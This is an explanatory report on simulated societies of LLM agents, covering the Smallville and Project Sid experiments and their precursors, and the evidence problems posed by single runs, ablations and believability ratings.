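# Simulating Societies with AI Agents in Game Worlds: Population Size and the Strength of the Evidence

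## What these simulations are and what they are used to study

A simulated society of AI agents is a computer program in which many characters share a virtual place and a large language model (LLM) makes each character's decisions. An LLM is a program, like those behind chatbots, that has learned to continue any text it receives by training on a very large body of text. Researchers put ten, a thousand or more of these characters into a small town or a Minecraft world, let simulated days pass, and then look at who made friends, who took which job, or whether anyone pays taxes. Two of the best-known examples are Smallville, a town of 25 agents from 2023, and Project Sid, a Minecraft world of up to 1,000 agents from 2024. Social scientists have run artificial societies with far simpler characters since around 1970, long before LLMs, and many of the arguments about what researchers can prove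 with such a society come from that earlier work.

### The loop of an LLM agent

An LLM on its own retains nothing between requests. Turning it into a character requires a second program around it, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly shows a large language model the character's situation and carries out the action the model chooses.

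Hyodo (2026), in *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents*, published a version small enough to read in full, including the prompts (the text that the harness sends to the model). Twenty agents move around a square grid that holds a café and a library, and two fires break out along the way. Every agent goes through the same cycle at every step:

1. Perceive. The harness collects what the agent could know from where it stands: its coordinates, how many others are in the same building and how many the building holds, who is nearby, and any fire close enough to notice.
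2. Recall. It adds a few notes that the agent wrote on earlier steps, along with messages from other agents.
3. Decide. The model receives this text twice. The first time it chooses what to say to its neighbors. Once the harness has delivered everyone's messages, the model chooses where to go.
4. Act. The second reply has to follow a fixed form: "move" or "stay", a direction, a note to remember, and a short reason. The program then moves everybody and the clock advances by one step.

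In Hyodo's sample prompt, Agent 3 is in the library, 8.06 cells from a fire. The prompt lists the fire's intensity as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the library's occupancy as 0.30. Hyodo deliberately left out words such as "dangerous" for the fire or "quiet" for the library, so that any decision to flee, warn the others or do nothing would come from the model. If the prompt had told agents to warn their neighbors, a wave of warnings would have been a built-in outcome, meaning one that the prompts, rules or scoring method largely fix in advance.

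Hyodo's agents keep only a short list of recent notes. In larger systems, the harness stores everything an agent has seen and done, then searches that record for what is relevant to the current situation. In both cases, the model relies only on the text it is given and what it learned in training.

### What a game world adds

In many multi-agent studies, the agents only talk. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, put debating agents in a category with no environment. When agents debate in a group chat, a message normally reaches everyone at once, and they give up nothing by talking. An embodied environment, by contrast, is a virtual world where agents have a position, must move to act, and perceive only what is near them.

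An agent's position limits whom it can talk to. Two agents on Hyodo's grid can talk only if they are close together and either both outdoors or both in the same building, so an agent at the café door cannot talk to one inside. An agent far from a fire learns of it only if somebody passes the news on, and the news may stop spreading before it reaches everyone. Exposure is the share of decisions that a given piece of social information reaches. It is close to total by design in a group chat, but in a simulated town the researcher has to measure it.

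Moving also takes time. Hyodo's agents cover one cell per step, and the centers of the café and the library are 30 cells apart, so an agent that switches its destination from one to the other can need 30 decisions to get there.

Game worlds can also enforce scarcity. In *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked with the game company NetEase to simulate the economy of an online game. Their agents carry an inventory, see which resources are nearby, and haggle over public and private chat. If an agent attempts a payment it cannot cover, the game's rules block it and the harness reports the reason to the model, whereas in a plain chat an agent can promise gold coins that don't exist.

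Finally, the program can record everything that happens, which a fieldworker in a real village cannot do. Over seven steps, Hyodo's twenty agents produced 140 records of memory and reasoning and 88 message deliveries. These records need careful reading, because the "reason" given for an action is also text generated by the model and may not be what produced the action. Some of what appears on screen comes from ordinary code instead of the model. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, the model picks an activity such as gathering resources, and pathfinding code moves the agent.

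### Where the method comes from

The economist Thomas Schelling did his early experiments without a computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Each was supposed to have at least four neighbors of its own kind among its eight nearest, and any that did not was moved to a spot where it would. Segregation emerged even though the rule did not call for it. According to American Scientist (2013), residents who would be happy with an even mix end up in enclaves where about 80 percent of their neighbors are of the same race.

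In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell placed such agents in a landscape of sugar, in a program called Sugarscape. Each agent looks as far as it can see, goes to the spot with the most sugar and eats it. Moving burns sugar, and an agent that runs out dies. When the landscape has seasons, agents migrate and hibernate, according to Brookings' page for Epstein and Axtell's book, *Growing Artificial Societies*. Agents also accumulate sugar, and this wealth ends up unevenly distributed, with a few rich agents and many poor ones. Sugarscape's agents had positions, limited sight and scarce food decades before anyone attached a language model to an agent.

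Other researchers studied games played by real people. In September 2005 Blizzard Entertainment added a monster to its online game World of Warcraft. The monster infected its attackers with a disease named Corrupted Blood, which spread to any character standing close by. Blizzard meant the disease to stay in the monster's lair, but a programming oversight let players carry it out in their pets, and computer-controlled characters who could not die passed it on in the cities. It could kill even the strongest players' characters within about thirty seconds. Some players with healing powers rushed to help. Others stood at the edges of infected towns to warn people off or hid in the wilderness, and a few deliberately caught the disease to spread it. Quarantine zones failed, and Blizzard ended the outbreak by resetting its servers.

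The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked Blizzard for data on the outbreak in World of Warcraft, but learned that it was a bug and that no usable data existed. Epidemiologists were still interested, because they normally have to assume how people will react to an epidemic, and here real people were reacting. The epidemiologist Nina Fefferman thought that players really did feel at risk. But a character who dies in the game comes back to life with damaged armor, so players had much less to lose than people in a real epidemic.

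LLM agents share features with both human players and rule-based simulations such as Sugarscape. As with players, nobody has to write a rule for what they do when a plague arrives. As with Sugarscape, the researcher can restart the world and change one thing. The agents' behavior draws on the model's training text, which includes a great deal about plagues, taxes and village life, and very probably covers Corrupted Blood.

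### What growing a pattern proves

Emergence here means a group-level pattern that no agent was instructed to produce, such as Schelling's enclaves. *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) made growing such patterns a standard of explanation. To explain a social regularity, researchers put a population of agents in a suitable space, let them interact under simple local rules, and see whether the regularity grows. Epstein's motto, in logical notation, is ∀x(¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex), which means that if you have not grown a pattern, you have not explained how it emerged.

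Growing a pattern in a simulation shows that the rules are sufficient to produce it, a property Epstein called generative sufficiency. That makes the rules a candidate explanation, but other rules may produce the same pattern, so Epstein rejected the idea that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2005) gave an example based on a simulation he and his colleagues had made of the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in Arizona until about 1300. If simulated Anasazi reached exactly the right settlements by stumbling around backward and blindfolded, nobody would accept that as an account of how the real ones lived.

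Segregation, Schelling's own subject, also shows that different motives can produce the same pattern. Neighborhoods can separate because people prefer their own kind, because they flee the other kind, or because they like mixed neighborhoods but refuse to be outnumbered. Schelling set aside organized discrimination and income differences, which also segregate people, and warned that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the collective pattern. A notebook page titled *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises the model's beauty but flatly denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America arose.

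A simulation that fails to match the historical record can be more informative than one that succeeds. When the Anasazi team gave its agents rules based only on the environment, the simulated population crashed around 1300, as the real one did, but some agents remained after the real population had left entirely. Lack of food alone therefore probably does not explain the departure, and Epstein suggested institutional or cultural causes. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), he reversed the procedure, starting from the pattern and having a computer search for rules that generate it. This should produce more candidate rules, but researchers still have to choose among them.

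For LLM agents, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tried to make that choice by experiment. They added one behavioral rule at a time, as a sentence in each agent's profile, to otherwise identical worlds. Of 23 rules across four worlds, 12 had effects whose 90 percent intervals lay entirely on the predicted side of zero. Two other findings are more worrying. In a world about cooperation spreading from partner to partner, some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so contagion could not have caused those changes. Different wordings of one rule, an aversion to inequality, could also push the outcome in opposite directions.

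Epstein's idea is harder to apply to LLM agents. The rules sufficient to produce a pattern in Sugarscape fit on an index card, but in an LLM society the sufficient conditions include the entire model, and nobody can list what it contains. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when a thousand agents in Minecraft divide into farmers and guards, the roles may have emerged from the interaction, or the model may have retrieved them from its training text.

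There is still a case for LLM agents. Larooij and Törnberg, who are mostly critical of the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling* (2025), note that people recognize social patterns, name them and build institutions around them, and that these institutions then shape behavior. Unlike Sugarscape agents, LLM agents can at least write that the distribution of sugar is unjust, and other agents can respond.

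### What a simulation can be about

In an invented example, thirty agents farm the land around a shared well. Their prompts give each of them a name, a plot and some grain, and don't mention taxes. On the fourth day, one agent suggests that every household put a tenth of its grain into a common store to pay for repairs. The agents argue about it at the market, and by the tenth day 24 of them are contributing. The experimenter then stops the simulation. This is one run, meaning one complete execution of a simulated world from its starting state.

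If the simulated village represents human villagers, the run produces little more than a hypothesis about them. Real farmers can go hungry, while the model draws on text about things like tithes, so its agents may not act as people would. Many of the eye-catching uses also simulate people. Van Duijn and colleagues describe simulations of political polarization, misinformation, a universal basic income and the shock of a hurricane, all of which would be hard or impossible to stage with real people. They recommend treating the results as hypotheses and pre-tests, and Hyodo takes much the same view.

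These simulations give much stronger evidence about AI agents than about human societies, because the agents are then the subject of the study and not a stand-in for people. Thirty agents on this model, with these prompts, did set up a levy, so it can happen. This doesn't show how often it happens or whether agents on another model would do it. Researchers have already found group effects that testing one agent at a time would miss. In the experiments that van Duijn and colleagues review, groups of LLM agents settled on shared conventions and developed collective biases even when the individual agents seemed unbiased.

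Other researchers may want to know why levies hold, rather than learn about farmers or language models. Perhaps agents pay because their neighbors can see who has not. The run shows that visible payment, together with everything else in that world, was enough, but not whether visibility mattered. Testing that takes an ablation, which means rerunning the experiment with one component removed to see what it contributes. Here, the experimenter would rerun the village with payments hidden. If about as many agents still pay over repeated runs, that is evidence against the idea, at least in this world.

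For a game studio, the simulated village may itself be the product. Xu and colleagues wanted to test economic policies for online games, which studios can seldom do on the live game, and they based their agents' profiles on real players' records. A studio learns from the village that a levy works mechanically, in that the store accepts grain and no agent found a way to duplicate sacks. It doesn't need to know whether medieval peasants would have agreed to the levy.

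Problems arise when researchers draw conclusions about one subject from evidence about another. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, found that early papers with LLM agents often did something close to this. They made claims about what a whole society did, based on evidence that individual agents functioned, frequently because human raters found them believable.

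### Runs and the three kinds of validity

If the question is whether villages adopt taxes, the thirty villagers count as one observation, because they all heard the same proposal and talked each other into it. In another run, the agent with the idea might meet a hostile neighbor first and drop it. Raising the population size (N), the number of agents that share one world, from thirty to a thousand makes the village bigger but still yields one observation. For each set of rules, Epstein generated many simulated histories, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the program's chance events), and then asked where the real history fell among them.

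Construct validity is whether a measure captures the concept it is named after. If an experimenter counts every agent that puts grain in the store as a taxpayer, the count will include an agent that leaves its sacks there only to keep them out of the rain. Measures of "religion" or "crime" can be much further from the concepts they are named after.

An experiment has internal validity if the thing the experimenter changed caused the difference between conditions. If the experimenter hides payments by moving the store into a shed at the edge of the village, and payment drops, secrecy might be the reason. But the walk might also be the reason, because it takes each agent several decisions that it could have spent farming. Liu and colleagues guard against this problem by keeping the same model, agent profiles, description of the world, starting conditions and order of interaction, so that only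 the added rule differs.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the simulation, for people or for AI agents in actual use. A village experiment can meet the other two standards perfectly and still lack external validity. Researchers test a claim about people by comparing the simulation with human data. They test a claim about AI agents by trying other models and prompts, and then agents in actual use. The studio tests its results on a live server with paying customers.

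## Smallville: 25 agents in a small town

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) started the current wave of simulated towns. The researchers built Smallville, a town with a café, a bar, a park, a college and a few shops, in the style of the life-simulation game The Sims. Its 25 characters were controlled by gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers wanted characters that people would find believable, for games and for trying out designs of social software. Others soon borrowed the design for social science, so it matters what the original study measured.

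### How an agent remembers and plans

Each agent starts with a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The program splits the description at the semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory. It then adds whatever happens within the agent's view, in plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty." Each entry in this list, called the memory stream, contains text and the times when the program created and last retrieved the entry.

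The stream soon outgrew what the 2023 model could read at once, and summarizing all of it worked badly. Asked from such a summary what she was passionate about, Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, gave a bland answer about events and cleanliness. So the program picks out a few memories instead, by scoring every entry against the current situation:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when it enters the stream, where brushing one's teeth is a 1 and a breakup is near the top. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts on similar subjects, and measures how close the two are. It then rescales each of the three scores so that the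 lowest memory gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The formula can weight each score differently, but Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1.

In an invented example, a customer asks Isabella how her party preparations are going. Her stream holds only three memories. The arrows show the rescaling.

| Memory | Hours since retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
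| Maria agreed to help decorate | 20 | 0.905 → 0.49 | 6 → 0.67 | 0.8 → 1.00 | 2.16 |
| Isabella quarreled with her sister | 40 | 0.818 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.4 → 0.33 | 1.33 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.2 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only two memories, the refrigerator memory is left out, although it is the most recent. A memory that has not been retrieved for a day keeps 89 percent of its raw recency score, so without rescaling, recency would hardly affect retrieval over a two-day simulation. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so it is more likely to be retrieved again.

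The stream also contains the agent's conclusions, which the program produces in a step called reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program shows the model the latest 100 entries and asks for three questions they could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, then asks the model for insights and the entries that support them. The program adds these insights, such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification," to the stream, where later reflections can build on them. In an example from Park and colleagues, Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with. Without reflections he picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he often passes but hardly talks to, whereas with reflections he picked Maria, who is also absorbed in research.

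Planning deals with a different failure, in which a model that chooses Klaus's next action from scratch each time sends him to lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. Each morning the program has the model plan the day in five to eight broad chunks, then break the plan into hours and finally into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step the program gives the model the agent's latest observations, and the model decides whether the agent should carry on or react. If the agent reacts, the program rewrites the plan from that moment on. If the agent starts a conversation, the model writes each line from the speaker's memories of the other agent and the dialogue so far.

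Each agent stores its observations, reflections and plans in the same memory stream, so it may later retrieve a wrong inference as if it were a fact.

### Two days in February

Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days and planted two pieces of news in the agents' initial memories. Isabella's included the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14, and Sam Moore's included his candidacy for mayor. At the end they asked every agent about both and checked each "yes" against the agent's memory stream to find the conversation in which it had heard the news. Eight of the 25 agents knew about Sam's candidacy. Thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party, and none of the agents that claimed to know had made it up.

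Five of the twelve agents who had heard about Isabella's party came, including Maria and Klaus, whom Maria had invited as her date. In interviews, three of the other seven said they had other commitments. The remaining four were interested but had not included the party in their plans for the day.

Acquaintance spread much further than the news did. The researchers asked each agent whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a pair as connected if both said yes. The density of this network, the share of all possible pairs that are connected, rose from 0.167 to 0.74. The average agent went from knowing about 4 of the other 24 to about 18. This is a weak measure of relationships, since "knowing of" someone can mean a single chat in the park. Only a small town can reach this density in two days, because in a town of 1,000 the average agent would have to know about 740 others.

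When asked whom they knew, agents falsely claimed to know another agent in 6 of 453 answers, or 1.3 percent. They also embellished things they did know, and Park and colleagues give no rate for those errors. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbor Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations*.

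Van Duijn and colleagues call the simulation largely but not fully unscripted, which seems right. The researchers chose the party's host, place and time, and wrote Maria's crush on Klaus into her description. The party could still have failed, since Isabella had to remember to invite people and they had to remember to come. No agent's instructions included the invitations, the decorating or the turnout, but the starting conditions made these likelier. Isabella runs a café where customers pass through all day, and the model's training had made the agents very agreeable. She rarely turned down a suggestion, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event at her Valentine's party, and after enough such suggestions she reported an interest in English literature. All of these numbers come from a single run.

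### What the hundred raters judged

The evidence that the architecture works comes from a separate study, in which researchers interviewed the agents after the two days. The 25 questions tested self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions ("Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?") and reflection. Each agent answered using the full architecture and three ablated versions that could not read some or all of the memory stream. A crowdworker who had watched a replay of that agent's life also wrote answers in its voice. One hundred raters, who also saw a replay and could look through the agent's memories, ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable.

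The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that works much like chess ratings.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Park and colleagues also report that the full architecture beat the version without memory by eight standard deviations. Here the standard deviation is the uncertainty of the TrueSkill rating, which shrinks as rankings accumulate, not the variation between raters. The crowdworkers are a modest benchmark, because the researchers had to replace four of the 25 sets of human answers for poor quality and say the answers were not the best people could do.

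Only the full architecture was run in the town. All the versions, including the ablated ones, answered from the memories it had gathered, because rerunning the town for each version would have produced different histories that are hard to compare. The study therefore shows that reflections and plans make an agent's answers more convincing, but not whether a town without them would have had a party. Later summaries describe the ablated agents as if they had been run in the town. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that without reflection the agents' behavior degenerated within 48 simulated hours, and van Duijn and colleagues say they lost coherence within hours. Neither claim matches any test in the original study.

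The larger issue is that believability is weak evidence about people, though it is enough for a game, where a shopkeeper only has to convince the players. The raters could check an answer against the agent's recorded life, so the measure captures some consistency, but they had no real John Lin to compare it with. An answer can be convincing simply because it fits what raters expect of a shopkeeper. Believability has nevertheless become the field's usual test. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling*, Larooij and Törnberg found that 22 of 35 studies relied on subjective judgments of this kind as their only primary validation, and 15 used nothing else. In the worst cases, researchers ask a language model to rate its own believability.

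Studying how accurately agents represent real people takes a different design. In a 2024 study with other colleagues, Park built agents from interviews with real people and compared how the agents and those people answered a national survey. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Infected Smallville* that the agents matched people's answers about 85 percent as well as people matched their own when asked again. The study tested individual survey answers, not behavior in a simulated town.

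### Running Smallville again

Choi and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a replication. They simulated the same two days three times, with the same town and 25 characters but with GPT-4.1-mini as the model, to study how the threat of disease changes social life. In each run, they split the simulation on the night of February 13. In one branch the agents read a news article about a swine flu epidemic before planning the next day, and in the other they read nothing. The first run also had a third branch with an article about type 2 diabetes, which is alarming but not infectious.

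| Town | Knew of the party | Came to the café during party hours |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, one run | 13 | 5 |
| Choi and colleagues, no article | 13, 12, 13 | 8, 6, 8 |
| Choi and colleagues, swine flu article | 13, 8, 11 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Choi and colleagues, diabetes article | 13 | 7 |

With a newer model, about as many agents heard about the party as in 2023, and rather more came. This makes it unlikely that the 2023 result was a fluke, but the runs varied less than three repetitions might suggest. The same five agents (Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam) came in all three runs without an article. Every run started with the same map, biographies and plan for a party, which seem to largely determine who came. The runs therefore don't show how often a different town of 25 agents would gather for a party.

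Choi and colleagues also changed the program. In the original code, a badly formed reply from the model could trigger a hard-coded fallback, such as a visit to the park, so some of the agents' apparent choices may have come from error handling. The new version forces replies into a fixed format to prevent this. The researchers also found that the yes-or-no decision on whether to start a conversation was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so they replaced it with a likelihood score. In pilot tests, some agents tried to arrange meetings over Zoom, which Smallville doesn't have, so the researchers restricted communication to face-to-face talk.

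Agents who had read the flu article held about half as many conversations on February 14 and spent 73 percent less time in places such as the café, the park and the shops. Most of the agents who knew about the party stayed away, and in two of the three runs Isabella postponed it. The prompts may have encouraged this. The planning prompt in the flu branch includes a request to work out how the news might affect the character's social interactions and a statement that a few neighbors had seemed unwell lately. Agents in the branch without an article got no such request. The diabetes branch partly addresses this concern, because agents there also read bad health news and seven still came to the party, but that branch was run only once.

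### Whether agents need all that memory

Later researchers have asked whether a simpler memory system than Smallville's would be enough. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine agents land and food and let them farm, trade or rob each other. Each agent's memory was a plain text log of the last 30 actions it had been involved in, without scores, reflections or plans. In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up subordinate to a single ruler. Memory mostly affected how long this took. Shorter logs slowed it, and with a log of only one day it took over 90 days on average, against 21 in the baseline run that the paper describes in detail. The outcome itself was largely due to the rules. Submission was permanent, and a ruler who submitted brought along all of its subordinates, so the number of independent agents could only fall.

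Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, cite that experiment as evidence that action logs are enough in simpler settings, and they gave their own five agents a log of ten rounds. The agents earn energy by answering exam questions and shut down when it runs out. Unlike Park's team, they reran the world without memory, five times per condition. When agents competed without memory, the share of hard questions among those they attempted rose from 38 to 57 percent, apparently because they couldn't recall earlier failures. So agents need some record of the past. But neither team compared a log with the Smallville architecture in the same world, and the evidence that a log is enough is only that interesting behavior appeared without that architecture.

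Selecting memories still seems to help with longer, more complex work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions. Agents with an active memory system completed over 80 percent of the tasks, while agents that had only a long context, meaning the model could read a lot of text at once, completed about 45 percent. The gap was much smaller in *Remember When It Matters* (2026), which tested agents on customer-service tasks. Showing the agent its entire memory bank at every step beat the baseline and came within 2.8 points of a system that chose which memories to show and when.

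Summarizing is probably the step that has aged worst. In the original interviews, the program retrieved a limited set of memories, condensed them, and had the model answer from the summary. Choi and colleagues found that this often lost critical information. When they instead gave the model up to 1,000 relevant memories in their original wording, its answers became substantially more accurate. That much text would not have fit into the prompt in 2023. Reflection is harder to judge, because the evidence for it is still mainly the interview rankings, and none of these studies reran Smallville without it.

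### What came after

Researchers have kept the general architecture of Smallville's agents but not its details. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation with LLMs, describes memory, reflection or summarization, planning and communication as the typical parts of an agent. Researchers have also changed how they use the method because it is expensive. Two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars and took several days to compute, and Xie, Kang and colleagues traced about 95 percent of the running time to the language model in *AI Metropolis* (2024).

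*GenWorld* (2026), a successor to Smallville, has a very different design. It simulates 196,608 residents of the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima. The researchers query a language model in advance about many types of situation and resident, and store its choices as probabilities. During the simulation, each resident looks up its situation and draws an action from these probabilities, without calling the model. The researchers compared the population with census tables and its commuting distances with a data set of people's movements. These comparisons test who lives in the city and how far they travel, not what they would say to each other, but Smallville had no such check against real people.

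## Project Sid: agents that take jobs and pay taxes in Minecraft

In 2024 a start-up called Altera put groups of agents into Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and craft them into tools, and described the results in *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024). The project is the best-known one to follow Smallville. Altera reran whole societies with part of the agents' architecture removed, which Park and colleagues never did with Smallville. The company aimed to build "digital humans", and its chief executive, Robert Yang, was a neuroscientist who had come from MIT.

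Project Sid is best known for a 500-agent world in which a religion spread. Its smaller experiments on jobs and taxes are a better source of evidence because they had repeated runs and some real controls. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and by August 2025, when the investor Prosus (2025) announced a funding round, the company behind the project had renamed itself Fundamental Research Labs and was moving from simulations to products.

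### Ten modules and one decision

An agent in Smallville works through its steps in order, so in a real-time game it could still be reflecting when it needs to respond to an attack. Altera's design, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), instead runs about ten modules at once. One stores and retrieves memories, one sets goals, one writes what the agent says, and one carries out actions such as mining. Many are calls to the language model with a prompt for their particular job. All the modules read from and write to a shared record, the Agent State, each at its own speed. Reflexes run on small, fast neural networks, while goal setting can take much longer.

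Yang described one of the simpler mechanisms, boredom, to the neuroscientist Mitchell (2025) in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*. An agent's boredom is a number that keeps rising and drops whenever a language model judges that something interesting has happened. When the number passes a threshold, the agent's decision-making module receives the message "You feel bored."

Running modules side by side creates a problem that Ahn and colleagues call incoherence. Suppose Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her talking module outputs "Sure thing!" while her action module independently sends her off to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he never received, and pass the mistake on to others. Altera also offered its agents as companions for human players, and Yang told Mitchell that players found it extremely frustrating when an agent said yes and then did nothing.

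PIANO keeps an agent's words and actions consistent through the Cognitive Controller, a module that makes all the high-level decisions. It receives a filtered summary of the Agent State, makes one decision, and broadcasts it to the other modules. If it decides that Abby should give Bob the pickaxe, the talking module writes a reply agreeing and the action module hands over the tool. If it decides that she should explore, she can tell him so. A single model call could also produce the words and the action together. Ahn and colleagues rejected that option because it would not scale to bodies that must coordinate gaze, facial expression and separate limbs, although Minecraft characters have very little of this to coordinate.

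Whoever designs the filter decides what the agent can take into account. The team notes that it can make agents highly sociable by always letting social information through, and Yang told Mitchell that "we essentially prompt them to be pro-social." Some of the friendliness in the later experiments is therefore a design choice. Altera had a reason to adjust this setting. According to its *What is Project Sid?*, agents that talked little and pursued their own goals hard made the fastest technical progress but failed at tasks that required cooperation.

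The published ablations don't measure how much incoherence the controller prevents, because none of them removes it. Even the stripped-down "baseline" agent includes it, along with memory and skill execution.

### What an agent can do alone

Before putting agents together, the team checked that a single agent could make progress in Minecraft. It started 25 agents with empty inventories, too far apart to meet, and told them to explore and gather items. It scored each agent by the number of different items it acquired, a reasonable measure of progress because getting some items requires having others. Mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, which takes smelted iron, which takes a furnace, coal and a stone pickaxe. After 30 minutes the average agent had 17 different items. Some had fewer than five, and the best had 30 to 40. Most of the variation came from where they started, since an agent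 that begins in a cave has to find its way out first.

The ablation removed the action awareness module, which compares what an agent expected an action to do with what happened. Ahn and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a villager that, when asked, says it is eating a bagel although it has no food. The false answer goes into later prompts, and the villager stops looking for something to eat. Agents without the module acquired fewer items. This result is clean because the team removed one component, ran each version five times, and scored agents from the game's inventories without a model's judgment. The agents also could not influence one another.

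In a longer test, 49 agents gathered items for four hours, and the number of different items they collected leveled off at around 320, a third of all those in the game. This count pools all 49 agents, so it does not show how far any one of them could get, although the team presents it that way.

Sid's results are long out of date as a measure of what agents can do in Minecraft. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents had finished the game by killing the Ender Dragon, 27 hours and 14 minutes after starting. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and died 605 times. This was a single run on Easy difficulty, but Sid's agents came nowhere near finishing the game. The design of Sid's social experiments is still useful.

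### Fifty agents and their opinions of each other

The team first tested its social awareness module in small scenes. In one, an agent shared a room with three characters, including Lila, who was affectionate, then annoyed, then affectionate again. The agent's view of her changed accordingly, but only with the module. In another scene, repeated six times, a chef with limited food and four hungry neighbors gave more to those he believed valued him.

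Then the team put 50 agents with distinct personalities on a randomly generated map for over four hours, or 12 days of game time, and let them choose whom to interact with, to test whether likeable agents ended up well liked. Each agent writes summaries of the others it knows. An LLM judge, a language model used to label or score what agents said or did, rated the feeling in these summaries from 0 (hate) to 10 (love), which gave every agent a "perceived" likeability. The judge also rated each agent's starting personality description to get its "true" likeability.

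Ahn and colleagues then fitted a straight line through the agents that at least five others had an opinion of. A slope of 1 would mean that an agent rated one point more likeable on paper was also one point better liked, and a slope of 0 that personality made no difference. The slope was 0.373 with the social modules and 0.161 without them. On the fitted lines, agents with a true likeability of 2 and 8 end up with these scores:

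| Agents | Slope | Perceived score if true score is 2 | Perceived score if true score is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With social modules | 0.373 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Without social modules | 0.161 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Agents with the modules were better at telling pleasant characters from unpleasant ones, though the unpleasant ones still got lukewarm ratings. The 95 percent intervals for the two slopes don't overlap, and the difference remains whether the team requires as few as one observer per agent or as many as eleven.

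The word "true" is a problem because the same model, with the same prompt, scored both sides of the comparison. If that model tends to rate gardeners highly, it will give high scores both to an agent described as a gardener and to summaries that mention its garden. Neither score draws on independent evidence, such as a human reader's opinion. The slope measures how much of a personality description survives when one agent acts it out and other agents write down their impressions. The ablation is still informative about that, because the same model judged both conditions and its biases can't easily explain why less came through without the modules. Friendship is a bigger claim, which would need evidence that agents sought each other out or helped each other. The chef's food is closer to such evidence than any of the 50-agent scores.

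The intervals also treat the agents as independent observations, although the agents in each condition apparently shared one world, since neither regression includes more than 48 agents. Yang told Mitchell that runs from the same starting point can turn out "pretty different", and without a second pair of worlds, nobody knows how much the two slopes would vary between runs.

Perceived and true likeability also agreed more closely when more agents had an opinion. The correlation rose from 0.65 with at least one observer to 0.91 with at least eleven. Ahn and colleagues suggest either gossip or averaging as the cause. Averaging seems enough to explain the rise, because the slope barely changed while the correlation increased, as happens when individual errors cancel out.

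### Thirty identical villagers

For the job experiment, the team put 30 agents in one village for 20 minutes and ran each version three times. All the agents had the same personality and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Their starting memories held the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave with ore, and the town hall. Every 5 to 10 seconds each agent set itself a "social goal", such as gathering oak planks for a shelter. Afterwards GPT-4o gave each agent a job title based on its goals, taken in sets of five.

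The villages ended up with farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and agents mostly stuck to their roles. But at 12 game days in four hours, 20 minutes is only one Minecraft day, so agents held these roles for at most one game day.

Ahn and colleagues published the prompt that produces the social goals. It contains the agent's name, the village's goal, the agent's personality, a summary of what the others are doing, and the agent's current subgoal. At the end, the agent is asked whether it wants to change that subgoal and told to "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one" or have already accomplished it. A subgoal like ensuring a stable food supply is never accomplished. In the published example of a farmer, all five goals are identical except that the last three start with "Continue focusing" instead of "Focus". The roles therefore seem to persist largely because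 of how the prompt is written.

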